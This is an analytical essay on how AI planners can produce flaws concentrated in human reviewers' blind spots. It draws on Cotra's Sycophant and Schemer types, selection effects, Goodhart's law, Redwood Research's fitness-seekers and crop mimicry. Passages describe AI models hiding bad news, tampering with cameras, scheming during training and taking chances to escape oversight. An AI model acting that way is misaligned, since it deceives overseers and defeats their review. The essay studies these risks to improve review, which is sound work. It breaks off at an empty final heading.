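# Between Adversarial and Fallible: How AI Planners Come to Produce Hidden Flaws, and What That Means for Review

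## The adversarial planner and the fallible planner

AI systems now draft plans, such as construction schedules, drug trials and rewrites of large pieces of software, which people then approve, change or reject. Human review is one of the main safeguards on these plans, and the right way to review them depends on what can go wrong with the system that writes them. Most discussion treats that system either as a capable but fallible worker, whose mistakes occur without regard to where reviewers will look, or as an adversary with its own aims, which puts flaws where nobody will look. Much of what worries people in practice fits neither description.

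The *planner* is the AI system that proposes plans for others to judge and carry out. The *reviewer* is the person, with or without AI help, who decides whether to accept a plan. A *flaw* is anything in a plan that would lead a well-informed reviewer to reject or change it. Every reviewer has *blind spots*, which are classes of flaws that the reviewer misses much more often than average.

### Who proposes and who chooses

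Eric Drexler clearly described this division of labour in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He contrasted it with the older picture of advanced AI as a single powerful agent, which holds its goals and plans internally, acts on them directly and may deceive the people trying to control it. In an open agency, people state a goal as a prompt. Several generative models return competing plans, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the proposals. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and deadlines, while monitors report results so that people can revise it. People make the choices, which Drexler called "a human function" in *Role Architectures* (2023), while AI systems supply evaluation and explanation.

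Drexler's later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, points out that human institutions already run large projects this way, and can send spacecraft to the Moon without anyone involved understanding the whole project. He had in mind work such as building a factory or developing a drug, and thought a single agent was adequate for driving a car. He also stressed that the structure describes roles, and that one large AI model could fill all of them. This matters for review because a critic built from the same model as the planner may well have the same gaps.

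The arrangement relies heavily on people's judgement of written plans. A plan must be clear enough for another system to execute, and Drexler suggested that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This removes one kind of secrecy, but a well-explained plan may not be a good one.

### What each picture asks of the reviewer

Drexler's own writings use both the fallible and the adversarial picture. *Role Architectures* assumes models that usually do roughly what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes, so the remedy is to keep the stakes of any one proposal low and leave room for revision. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) treats the components as actors that might deceive people and collude with one another. Its remedy is to use many different systems, restrict what they can communicate and give some of them the job of finding fault with the others,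 so that a single honest critic can thwart collusion. This is a good answer to collusion, but a critic that shares the planner's blind spot will miss the flaw without colluding.

A fallible planner's flaws arise without regard to what the reviewer can see, so sampling and error-checking are sensible tools. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 randomly chosen items out of 500 and finds 2 flaws. The reviewer can estimate that the whole plan contains about 20. If two reviewers each miss one flaw in five, and their misses are independent, they will both miss one in twenty-five. The planner's explanations, its sources and its estimate of where it is unsure can also help, because they are imperfect but not shaped to mislead the reviewer.

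An adversarial planner chooses its flaws, and hides them, to serve an aim the reviewer would reject. It may need only one flaw, and a random sample of 50 of those 500 items would miss a single planted flaw nine times out of ten. Two reviewers with similar training no longer miss things independently, because the planner looks for whatever both of them would miss. Everything it supplies becomes suspect, including the list of alternatives that it rates as worse. Eli, a commenter on an AI safety forum, sketched a planning system that would explain its plans in very simple terms, write textbooks where the user needed them and point out the consequences most likely to upset the user. Eli concedes in the same notes that if the AI optimises against the human, the design offers ample opportunities for deception. If the planner is adversarial, the reviewer has to redo the important calculations from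 data the planner never touched, which can take nearly as much work as writing the plan.

One can assume the planner is adversarial without believing it is. Computer scientists routinely test an algorithm against the worst possible input, whether or not they expect an attacker, because they don't know which inputs it will get.

### Satan's computer and Murphy's

The contrast is older than AI planners. *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, drew it for cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to establish who they are dealing with. Most engineering, they observed, assumes a more or less good computer and a fairly bad program. This is Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by accident. A network under an opponent's control is Satan's computer, and its answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient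 possible moment". Errors went undiscovered for years in protocols only a few messages long. It took seventeen years for anyone to notice that an intruder could sit in the middle of one of Needham's own protocols and impersonate one party to the other.

Their simplest example shows why preparing for accidents is poor preparation for attacks. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. Accidental damage to a strip would normally produce a card that fails, so the bank could have tested for damage indefinitely without discovering the fraud.

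*Schneider on Security* attributes the difference to incentives. Natural events cause component failures at rates nobody controls, operator errors depend on training, and design mistakes depend on the system's complexity relative to its developers' skill. None of these becomes more frequent because somebody stands to gain from it. The text also argues that Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods for keeping a system working when some components behave arbitrarily, is not enough to resist attack. These methods work only if a limited number of components fail together, but an attacker who finds a hole in one copy of a program has usually found it in every identical copy.

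Even so, the 1995 paper links accident and malice more closely than its title suggests. Anderson and Needham cited surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting design and management blunders. In one electricity meter, the designers protected the amount of credit on a prepaid token but forgot to protect the tariff code, so a token with a tiny tariff could keep the meter running almost forever. An honest mistake can therefore do damage through a process that is far from random. With the meter, that process was a search by thieves, but other processes can also pick out the flaws that checks miss.

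### Cotra's third candidate

Ajeya Cotra gave an early name, the Sycophant, to a planner between the two extremes in *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* (2021), a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog. She asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without CVs or references. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help. Some are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Others are Schemers, who want the company for their own ends.

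Cotra considered three tests the child could set. Asking candidates to explain their strategies favours whatever sounds good to an eight-year-old. Choosing the adult whose decisions best match the child's own rewards bad decisions, and a Schemer can imitate them anyway. Hiring whoever made things appear to go best during a trial period rewards appearances. All three types can pass each test. The child stands for people training a powerful model, who mostly see its behaviour and very little of what produces it.

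Cotra's example of a Sycophant is a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers seem to make a lot of money, and so learns to put them into Ponzi schemes. Cotra thought that if people later discovered this and penalized the model, it might start correcting their errors, or it might learn to hide its behavior better, and it is not clear how anyone would tell which had happened. A Schemer poses a separate threat to review because it acts just as a Saint would during training so that it can keep its own goal for later.

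But these types classify planners by motive, which is a rather poor way to sort flaws. A Saint can be wrong, and one reader commented under the post that a Saint with a slightly mistaken idea of your interests could still cause a catastrophe. The Sycophant type covers at least two different cases. One candidate has a terrible strategy that sounded good to the child and will faithfully carry it out, perhaps believing in it. Elsewhere in the post, Sycophant models lie, hide bad news and tamper with cameras, which is hard to do without recognizing that the news is bad. Cotra also reported that optimists find the scheme too anthropomorphic because they expect models to act from something more like habit than long-term goals.

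More recent writing for policymakers has kept a middle category and arranged everything along one spectrum. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno describes a range from ordinary errors, through strategic misbehaviour in pursuit of an assigned or learned objective, to persistent malign objectives. Musheno puts the worst current findings, which come from staged experiments, in a "gray zone" between the ends. A single spectrum is fine for ranking how alarmed to be, but it has no obvious place for a flaw that is unintended yet as well hidden as one planted by an adversary.

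### Clustering, awareness and responsiveness

When we call a planner adversarial, we answer three separate questions at once. Suppose a planner drafts plans for small clinics, including one beside a river. Its plan for that clinic sets the ground floor too low because it underestimates the flood risk. The reviewer is a city engineer who knows structures and costs well but seldom reads the hydrology appendix.

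*Clustering* is the degree to which a planner's flaws fall in the reviewer's blind spots. It is a pattern over many flaws, so one low flood estimate can't establish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer misses 60% of hydrology flaws and 10% of all others. Planner A produces 100 flaws over a year, 10 of them in hydrology, and 15 get past her (6 in hydrology and 9 elsewhere). Planner B also produces 100, but 70 are in hydrology, and 45 get past her (42 in hydrology and 3 elsewhere). She catches 85 of A's flaws and only 55 of B's, so if she judges by what she finds, B will seem more careful. Clustering also depends on both the planner and the reviewer, so B's flaws may not cluster at all if a hydrologist reviews the plans instead.

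*Awareness* is whether the planner represents the flaw as a flaw. A planner is aware if its internal working contains a higher flood level and marks the figure in the plan as too low, and unaware if its working treats the low figure as the correct one. A planner can have the right number and still be unaware, for example if it reads a newer river survey but never connects it with the height of the floor. Awareness in this sense requires neither consciousness nor a bad motive.

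*Responsiveness* is whether the planner's flaws change when the review changes, either at once or through retraining. Suppose the city adds a hydrologist to the review. A planner with the new checklist in its instructions might change its next plan, while another might change only after its developer retrains it on the hydrologist's verdicts. An unresponsive planner keeps underestimating floods, so the hydrologist keeps catching the error. A responsive planner may stop making the flood errors, which is welcome, or its errors may move to the soil survey, which nobody reads. Someone who looks only at the flood estimates will see the same improvement in both cases.

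The answer to all three questions is "no" for the pure fallible planner and "yes" for the pure adversary. We can tell a coherent story for each of the other six combinations. The stories below are invented. Clustering is a matter of degree, but it appears as yes or no to keep the table small.

| Clustering | Awareness | Responsiveness | How the flood risk comes out too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The pure fallible planner misreads a rainfall table, as it misreads cost and load tables elsewhere, whoever is reviewing. |
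| Yes | No | No | Planner and engineer rely on the same outdated flood map. A new reviewer would catch the error, and the planner would keep making it. |
| No | Yes | No | The client's brief prescribes an obsolete flood standard. The planner's working marks the figure as too low and the plan uses it anyway, as it uses every bad figure in a brief. |
| No | No | Yes | The planner makes scattered mistakes, and retraining on reviewers' corrections reduces the ones they catch. |
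| Yes | Yes | No | The planner knowingly understates floods to keep costs down, which happens to suit this engineer's weakness. It does the same in front of a hydrologist. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Training has reinforced whatever passed review, low flood estimates included. After the hydrologist arrives, retraining shifts the errors to the soil survey. The planner never represents any of them as errors. |
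| No | Yes | Yes | The planner skips calculations when its instructions mention no audit, and its working records which ones. The gaps are all over the plan. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The pure adversary wants the clinic on this site for reasons of its own. It understates the flood risk because the engineer won't look, and turns to the soil survey once a hydrologist will. |

The planner with the outdated flood map fits the usual terms awkwardly. It is fallible by definition, because its flaws arise without regard to what the reviewer can see, yet the engineer's error-checking fails on it much as it would on an adversary. A planner's combination of properties can also change over time. If it learns from corrections, it loses the mistakes people catch and keeps the others, so scattered flaws can become clustered. Cotra's Sycophant could belong in either of two rows, both of which have clustering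 and responsiveness but only one of which has awareness.

The engineer cannot tell from the clinic plan alone which of the eight rows describes her planner, because the same low flood level could appear in any of them. To learn about clustering, she would need many plans and a second check better than her own. To learn about awareness, she would need evidence about the planner's internal workings. To learn about responsiveness, she would need to compare its plans before and after a change in the review.

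## How selection hides flaws without anyone intending it

Selection alone can concentrate flaws in a reviewer's blind spots, even if the planner makes mistakes at random and knows nothing about the reviewer. *Selection* here means any process that keeps or reinforces outputs based on their scores, including choosing among plans and training a model. Review can select by filtering, where each plan passes or fails, or by ranking, where the best-looking plan wins. These two methods affect hidden flaws differently, as an example with invented numbers shows.

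### When review filters

Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans. A reviewer passes all the sound ones, 10% of those with a visible flaw, and 90% of those with a flaw in one of her blind spots.

| | Submitted | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| Visible flaw | 240 | 24 | 216 |
| Hidden flaw | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 778 | 222 |

Hidden flaws made up 60 of the 300 flaws before review, or 20%, and 54 of the 78 that remained afterwards, or 69%. The planner had finished its work before the review began, and the review removed six hidden flaws and added none. Even so, someone who examined only the accepted plans might well conclude that the planner was good at hiding flaws. As a share of all plans, hidden flaws rose only from 6% to 7%, because the review reduced the number of plans. Flawed plans overall fell from 30% to 10%, so the review did a lot of good.

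The reviewer's own records are misleading in the opposite direction. Of the 222 plans she rejected, 216 had visible flaws, so 97% of the flaws she knows about are the kind she is good at finding. Unless one of the other 54 causes trouble later, she has no reason to think she is missing much.

More review of the same kind strengthens the effect. Each round multiplies the odds that a surviving flaw is hidden by 9, the ratio of the two pass rates (90/10). The odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 9 to 4 after one review. If a second reviewer has the same pass rates and judges independently of the first within each class, they reach 81 to 4. By then 95% of the remaining flaws are hidden, though they affect only about 6.5% of the remaining plans.

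Software testers have called this the "pesticide paradox" since 1990, when Boris Beizer described it in *Software Testing Techniques*. In the passage that testRigor's *The Pesticide Paradox* quotes, Beizer wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". The name implies slightly more than the quotation does, because insects that survive a pesticide pass their resistance to their offspring, whereas a bug in a finished program doesn't reproduce. A set of tests may stop finding bugs simply because developers have fixed every bug it can detect. The remaining bugs spread in a similar way to resistant insects only when developers copy the surviving code or train the next model on work that passed.

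Beizer also observed that software tends to grow until it reaches the limits of what its developers can manage, so removing the easy bugs makes room for new features with subtler ones. Plans could follow the same pattern. If review reliably removes the visible flaws, people may give the planner bigger projects, where a steady 6% or 7% of hidden flaws would do more damage.

### When review ranks

In the second process, the reviewer compares several candidates and takes the one that looks best, as people do in Drexler's open agency.

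Suppose 2% of plans contain a hidden flaw that makes them look better than any sound plan. An underestimated flood risk could do this for the riverside clinic, because a lower floor is cheaper and the engineer doesn't see the added risk. The winner is then flawed whenever at least one candidate has the flaw. For *n* independent candidates, the probability of this is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one plan, 18% for the best of 10, 51% for the best of 35 and 87% for the best of 100.

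The planner is no worse in the last case than in the first. The reviewer has just chosen from more candidates, and keeps selecting the flaw because it makes a plan look good. Filtering does not depend on the number of plans in this way. If the planner had submitted 10,000 plans instead of 1,000, every percentage in the table would be the same. Adding a filter before the ranking would not help much. If it let through 90% of these flaws, the figure for 100 candidates would drop only from 87% to 84%.

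The assumption that a flawed plan outscores every sound plan matters a great deal. If the flaw had no effect on a plan's score, the best of 100 would be flawed 2% of the time, the same as a plan picked at random. If the flaw lowered the score, ranking would help remove it. In an intermediate case, where the scores of sound plans follow a bell curve and the flaw adds one standard deviation to a plan's score, the best of 100 is flawed about 15% of the time. The danger in ranking therefore depends on whether hidden flaws make plans look better. Many do, because a plan that omits a cost or a safety step looks cheaper or simpler.

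### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the highest. If three options each have a true value of zero, and their unbiased estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With four options the average is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. A person who always takes the top option and expects its estimated value will therefore be disappointed on average.

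Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option that is truly best "best". Then:

estimate(chosen) − value(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best)

The first step holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first expression, the disappointment, must average zero or more.

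When all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the mistake lies in the naive estimate of what the choice will deliver, not in the choice itself. The overestimate also persists when the options are fairly easy to tell apart. Smith and Winkler tried three options spaced one standard deviation apart, where the truly best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. Their paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22, but that figure was too low because of a simulation error, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised it to 0.54.

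Filters produce a similar effect. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes how people systematically overvalue uncertain options that they accept because the estimated value clears a positive threshold. A plan that only had to be good enough will therefore also tend to turn out worse than estimated.

Shared errors weaken the curse. If two equally good options are each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated, and the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one looks too good. If the errors always match, the chance falls to 50% and the winner's estimate is right on average. But if a hundred clinic plans all rely on the same outdated flood map, the engineer can't discover the map's error by comparing them, even though choosing among them doesn't make it worse.

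Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. This moves extreme estimates closer to that expectation, and if the probabilities are right, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from. This is a serious difficulty for plan review, since the reviewer would need to know how often a plan looks brilliant because of a flaw she can't see.

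### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In the 2% example, ranking inflates expectations and also makes the reviewer far more likely to end up with a flawed plan than if she had drawn one at random. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large gaps between measure and goal are. Long tails favour the strong version. A rare flaw that lifts a plan above every sound rival is a crude example of a very large gap.

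*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, closely resembles the optimizer's curse. If a score equals true quality plus noise, selecting high scores also selects for noise that happened to raise them. This affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players on height alone, and describes this variant as the easiest to overcome, using the same Bayesian correction.

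Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches options unlike those people tested the measure on. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate, so its readings stop tracking damage when damage is worst. A cost formula that works for ordinary clinics may be badly wrong about the cheapest of ten thousand designs, which is cheapest partly because it is unusual. This variant is harder to foresee because the measure can work well until the search reaches such options.

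In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the measure and breaks its link with the goal. An engineer who notices that good plans have long appendices might start demanding long appendices, and she would get them without getting better plans. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models optimised against a learned score, gives a similar example. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers of no higher quality. The paper classifies this as causal Goodhart. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definition, it would be a worse case of regressional Goodhart, because selecting long answers is different from making answers longer.

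Only adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the reviewer's score is true quality plus an error, and an agent favours options for which its private benefit multiplied by that error is large. Across all the options, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's benefit. Once the reviewer keeps the high scorers, whose errors tend to be large and positive, the two become correlated, and her choices start to serve the agent. The 2022 paper on overoptimization did not study this variant because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

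The agent in that model exploits the same errors that ordinary selection finds by accident. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the accidental case, in which a powerful system "neutrally" optimising a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy is too high.

### Selection over many generations

Each selection described so far happened once. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates repeated selection in a population of artificial models, each holding a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value, which is its effect on the world, and an alignment signal, which is how well it does on a test. Models with better test scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its value is negative and its signal is positive. This definition is based on outcomes, and nothing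 in the simulation intends to deceive anyone.

If value and signal follow a joint bell curve centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π). This share is 25% with no correlation, about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero with perfect correlation.

In a version with three clusters of beliefs (benign, neutral and deceptive), when the deceptive cluster began as 0.1 of the population, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 0.318, with a standard deviation of 0.063 across runs. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share tripled. The 0.1 is the size of one cluster, while the 0.318 is the share of beliefs from any cluster that have negative value and a positive signal. The neutral cluster's average value is only just above zero, so some of its beliefs would have counted as deceptive from the start.

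The simpler version, which allows a fairer comparison, had no correlation between value and signal. In it, the deceptive share rose from the formula's 0.25 to an average of 0.347. This closely resembles the filter's effect. The test removes beliefs that score badly, so harmful beliefs that score well make up a larger share of those that remain, but the share of harmless beliefs that score well grows just as much. The average true value ended close to zero, where it started.

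In this version, which copied models without changing them, the harshness of selection made little difference. When Eicher let copies acquire new beliefs at random, harsh selection could act on those beliefs, and the process became more like ranking. Under the harshest selection, average test scores reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without the new beliefs. But average true value fell from −0.058 under the mildest selection to −0.083 under the harshest.

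Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell. A test whose signal tracked value better over time reduced the deceptive share but lowered scores somewhat. Combining both changes with random new beliefs gave the best results, though Eicher did not test the pairs that would show which combination mattered. The simulated beliefs are independent of one another and simply add up, which is very different from how a trained network works. The simulation is better evidence that selection *can* produce such patterns than that it has done so in any real AI system.

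### The same behaviour from different motives

Training a single model is also a form of selection, but among patterns of thinking rather than plans. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to reason about which patterns would lead an AI to act, during training, in ways that cause those same patterns to survive and shape its behaviour in deployment. A pattern's success at this is its *fitness*.

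Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motive that could each come close to maximum fitness. They can be placed along a causal chain in which certain habits earn a high score, the score gets the model selected, and selection gives it influence. A *fitness-seeker* wants the influence or something just before it in the chain, such as the score. A schemer wants something further along, which the influence would help it obtain. A kludge is a bundle of habits from the start of the chain that together happen to get the model selected, though none of them aims at selection. The optimists Cotra reported, who expected models to act from something like habit, were imagining a planner of this kind.

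Suppose training has rewarded clinic plans that pass the engineer's review, and low flood estimates help them pass. A fitness-seeker writes a low estimate because it will score well. A schemer does so because scoring well will get it deployed, and it can then pursue its own goals. A kludge has only learned to favour cheap foundations and whichever flood map gives the lower estimate. All three give the engineer the same plan. Watching more of the same training would not help her tell them apart, because training selected all three for the behaviour she would be watching.

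The motives matter once circumstances change. If the city announces that a hydrologist will join the review, a fitness-seeker and a schemer would probably both correct their flood figures at once, while a kludge might keep producing flawed ones until it is retrained. The schemer, unlike the kludge, would also have a reason to take a real chance to escape oversight.

Behaviour in training can't settle which family emerges, so other considerations have to. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, that it should seek fitness only while this serves its long-term goal. If training never requires that reasoning, it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. No experiment yet supports this argument about what training tends to favour. The families are also idealised, and real models may well mix them. With suitable training methods, well-meant motives might also come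 close to maximum fitness. This account also leaves out goals that an AI system might develop after training, either by reflecting on the goals it has or by picking up new ones from other AI systems.

Developers can look for a model's motives by changing its incentives. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, they truthfully offer a model control over its training process inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes them. An *influence-seeker*, the kind of fitness-seeker that wants above all to remain in use, would decline, because accepting might lead the developers to withdraw it.

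Selection can hide motives in the same way it hides flaws. A developer who keeps retraining until the model passes every such test removes the motives that the tests can detect. The result may be a well-meaning model, an influence-seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that has learned to disbelieve the offer. Redwood Research thinks competition makes such retraining hard to avoid, since the alternatives are to deploy a model with visible problems or to fall behind.

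## Mimicry and camouflage in nature

Barnyard grass, a weed of rice paddies, has come to look like rice because farmers spent centuries pulling out the plants they could recognise as weeds. The farmers neither planned nor wanted this. Weeding filters plants much as review filters plans, except that the surviving weeds set seed, so the traits that had hidden them were more common the following year.

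Crop mimicry is also called Vavilovian mimicry, after Nikolai Vavilov, an early twentieth-century Russian plant scientist who proposed that some weeds had adapted to the ways early farmers controlled them. According to McElroy's *Vavilovian Mimicry*, it requires a model (the crop), a mimic (the weed) and an operator (the person, animal or machine that tells the two apart). In plan review, the operator is the reviewer, and the mimic is a flawed plan that resembles a sound one.

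### How barnyard grass came to resemble rice

Most barnyard grass sprawls along the ground, and its stems are often red. The kind that mimics rice grows upright and has green stems (*Hiding in plain sight*, Washington University in St. Louis, 2019), and its leaves have become narrower (The New York Times, 2013). The resemblance saved the weeds from being pulled up. It also helped them spread, because farmers often mistook the seedlings for rice and transplanted them into the paddies (*Revised Barnyardgrass Factsheet*, GROW, 2025).

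A team from Zhejiang University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Washington University traced the genetic history of the mimics. In 2017 they grew more than 800 samples of the grass from across China in an experimental paddy, with three replicates of each. They repeated the work in 2018 with about 250 of the samples. One of the researchers recalls in *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* that they treated the weeds as strictly as they would rice.

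The team also compared the genomes of mimics and non-mimics from the Yangtze River basin, and found that the mimics had evolved from the non-mimics as recently as 1,000 years ago and had gone through a period when their population was small. The mimics hold their side shoots (tillers) close to the main stem, which makes them look like rice at the seedling stage. Selection had acted on stretches of the genome containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape, including *LAZY1*, which controls the angle of the tillers.

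The date fits the history of Chinese farming. WashU notes that during the Song dynasty the region's economic centre was moving from the Yellow River to the Yangtze and the population was growing fast. This presumably meant more rice and more weeding. Genomes can show that selection favoured a certain shape, but not what caused that selection. Growing upright might also help a weed compete for light in a crowded paddy. The green stems are harder to explain by competition for light, and together with the likeness to rice at the seedling stage they make weeding the most plausible cause. Fan Longjiang of Zhejiang University called the process "unintentional selection similar to domestication".

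A weed that comes to resemble a crop can also become useful to the farmer. Rye and oats began as weeds among other cereals, such as wheat, and became crops themselves through the same kind of selection. If a check rewards something valuable, such as a large grain, the easiest way to pass may be to have it. Barnyard grass, however, passed a check on stems and leaves, which it could do without producing rice.

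### Blue jays and digital moths

Nobody can rerun a thousand years of rice farming without the weeding, but an experiment on camouflage included a similar comparison. Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, had four captive blue jays hunt for digital moths, which were small grey triangles on a speckled background. A jay that pecked a moth got a food pellet. Half of the screens contained no moth, and a jay that found nothing pecked a green circle to move on.

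At the end of each day, a computer bred a new generation of 200 moths. A moth that the jays had missed was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average moth they had found, and random mutations altered the patterns of the offspring. Bond and Kamil ran this process three times, each for 100 generations from the same starting population.

They compared the results with two sets of 200 simulated lines that no jay hunted. In one set, the unselected lines, every moth had the same chance of breeding. In the other, a moth's chance depended on how well it was camouflaged, based on the jays' average performance, but not on how common its pattern was.

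| | Starting population | Last five generations | Compared with unselected lines | Compared with lines where rarity made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the background | 0.47 | 0.60 | Higher in all three runs | Lower in all three runs |
| Variety of patterns | 0.27 | 0.53 | Higher in two of three runs | Higher in all three runs |

The jays caused only part of the rise in camouflage from 0.47 to 0.60. The unselected moths also became slightly harder to see, because the starting population happened to be a little more conspicuous than unselected moths tend to be over the long term. Even so, the hunted moths ended up better hidden than the unselected ones in every run.

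The last column of the table reflects how the jays searched. They were good at spotting moths that looked like the one they had just found. Among the best-camouflaged moths, those that looked different from the last one were much more likely to escape. A moth could therefore survive by being unfamiliar as well as by matching the background, which allowed some fairly visible patterns to persist as long as they were rare. Similarly, an engineer who has just caught two flood errors and is looking for a third could miss an odd mistake in the soil survey. Jays are very different from engineers, though, so this would need testing on people.

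The jays found 92% of the most conspicuous moths, 89% of the middle group and 76% of the best hidden. Their overall success stayed nearly constant within each run, even as the moths became better hidden. The birds adjusted too, and found well-hidden moths more often when most of the other moths were also well hidden. Their accuracy rose from one run to the next. A reviewer who catches the same share of flaws every year therefore can't conclude that the flaws have stayed equally easy to find.

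That balance can fail. In an earlier experiment with fixed patterns, Bond and Kamil introduced a new moth that was so distinctive and well hidden that the jays seldom found one. It drove every other pattern to extinction.

### Whether a weed can deceive

The New York Times called barnyard grass a "master deceiver". Under the traditional philosophical definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief, so a weed, which has no intentions, can be a deceiver only figuratively. Requiring intent separates deception from honest error, but it also excludes cases that biologists routinely call deception. For example, female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond.

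The philosopher Brian Skyrms offered a definition without intent in his book *Signals* (2010). It starts from how much a signal changes the probability of some state of the world. The information that signal *m* carries about state *q* is

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q given m) / P(q) ]

This is positive if the signal makes the state more likely and negative if less likely. For Skyrms, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and this benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

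Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the seedlings in a paddy are rice, 10% are mimic weeds and 10% are ordinary weeds. A farmer sees that one seedling looks like rice, which rules out an ordinary weed. The probability that it is rice rises to 89%, and the probability that it is a mimic to 11%. If it is a mimic, the farmer has received misinformation by Skyrms's test, because the probability of a false state, that the seedling is rice, has gone up.

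Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, reject this test. They imagine a ball under one of three cups. If you turn over the third cup and find nothing, the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from a third to a half. One of those two cups is empty, so a false possibility has become more probable, but you have learned something and nobody has misled you. They propose that a signal misleads only if it leaves the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

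Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward result that the *Photuris* female is sneaky but no longer deceptive. When the mimicry was new, her flash misled males by making a *Photinus* female seem much more likely than a *Photuris* one. Once the males' responses have adjusted to the mimics, the flash only rules out the possibility that neither kind of female is there.

The same reasoning would exonerate the weed, but only because the example listed three possibilities. A farmer deciding whether to pull up a seedling needs to know whether it is rice or a weed. The rice-like look lowers the probability of a weed from 20% to 11%, which makes her belief less accurate if the seedling is a weed. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a plan faces the same kind of two-way question.

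Fallis and Lewis also think Skyrms is too quick to conclude that the sender benefits. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points where the full truth would have earned 0. But an uninformative signal would have earned 12, so the misleading one should become rarer over time, and its presence may be an accident. They keep Skyrms's core view that a deceptive signal misleads and benefits its sender in a way that explains why it keeps being sent. They drop the requirement that the receiver be worse off, since people tell white lies for the listener's good.

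Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deception without mentioning benefit. They call something deceptive if it has the function of misinforming and does misinform. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. A function can come from natural selection or from somebody's intention, so the definition covers both camouflage and lies. It excludes honest mistakes. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms the others, but alarm calls exist because they have been right often enough.

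Critics asked what misinformation could mean in an animal without beliefs. In *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), Artiga and Paternotte reply that a deceptive trait partly copies a model, and that its function is to put the receiver in the state the model would cause, when that state is false. The weed fits this definition easily, because the farmer treats it as rice and it isn't. Monarch and viceroy butterflies do not fit, because both taste unpleasant. Their resemblance stops a bird from telling them apart but doesn't put it in a false state.

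Camouflage against a background is harder to classify. It counts as deception if the predator has something like the thought that no prey is present, because the camouflage then sustains that false thought. If the predator has no thought about prey, the camouflage only keeps it from learning that prey is present. A jay that pecked the green circle was presumably treating the screen as empty, so the camouflage of Bond and Kamil's moths may well count as deception.

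### What the definition changes for a reviewer

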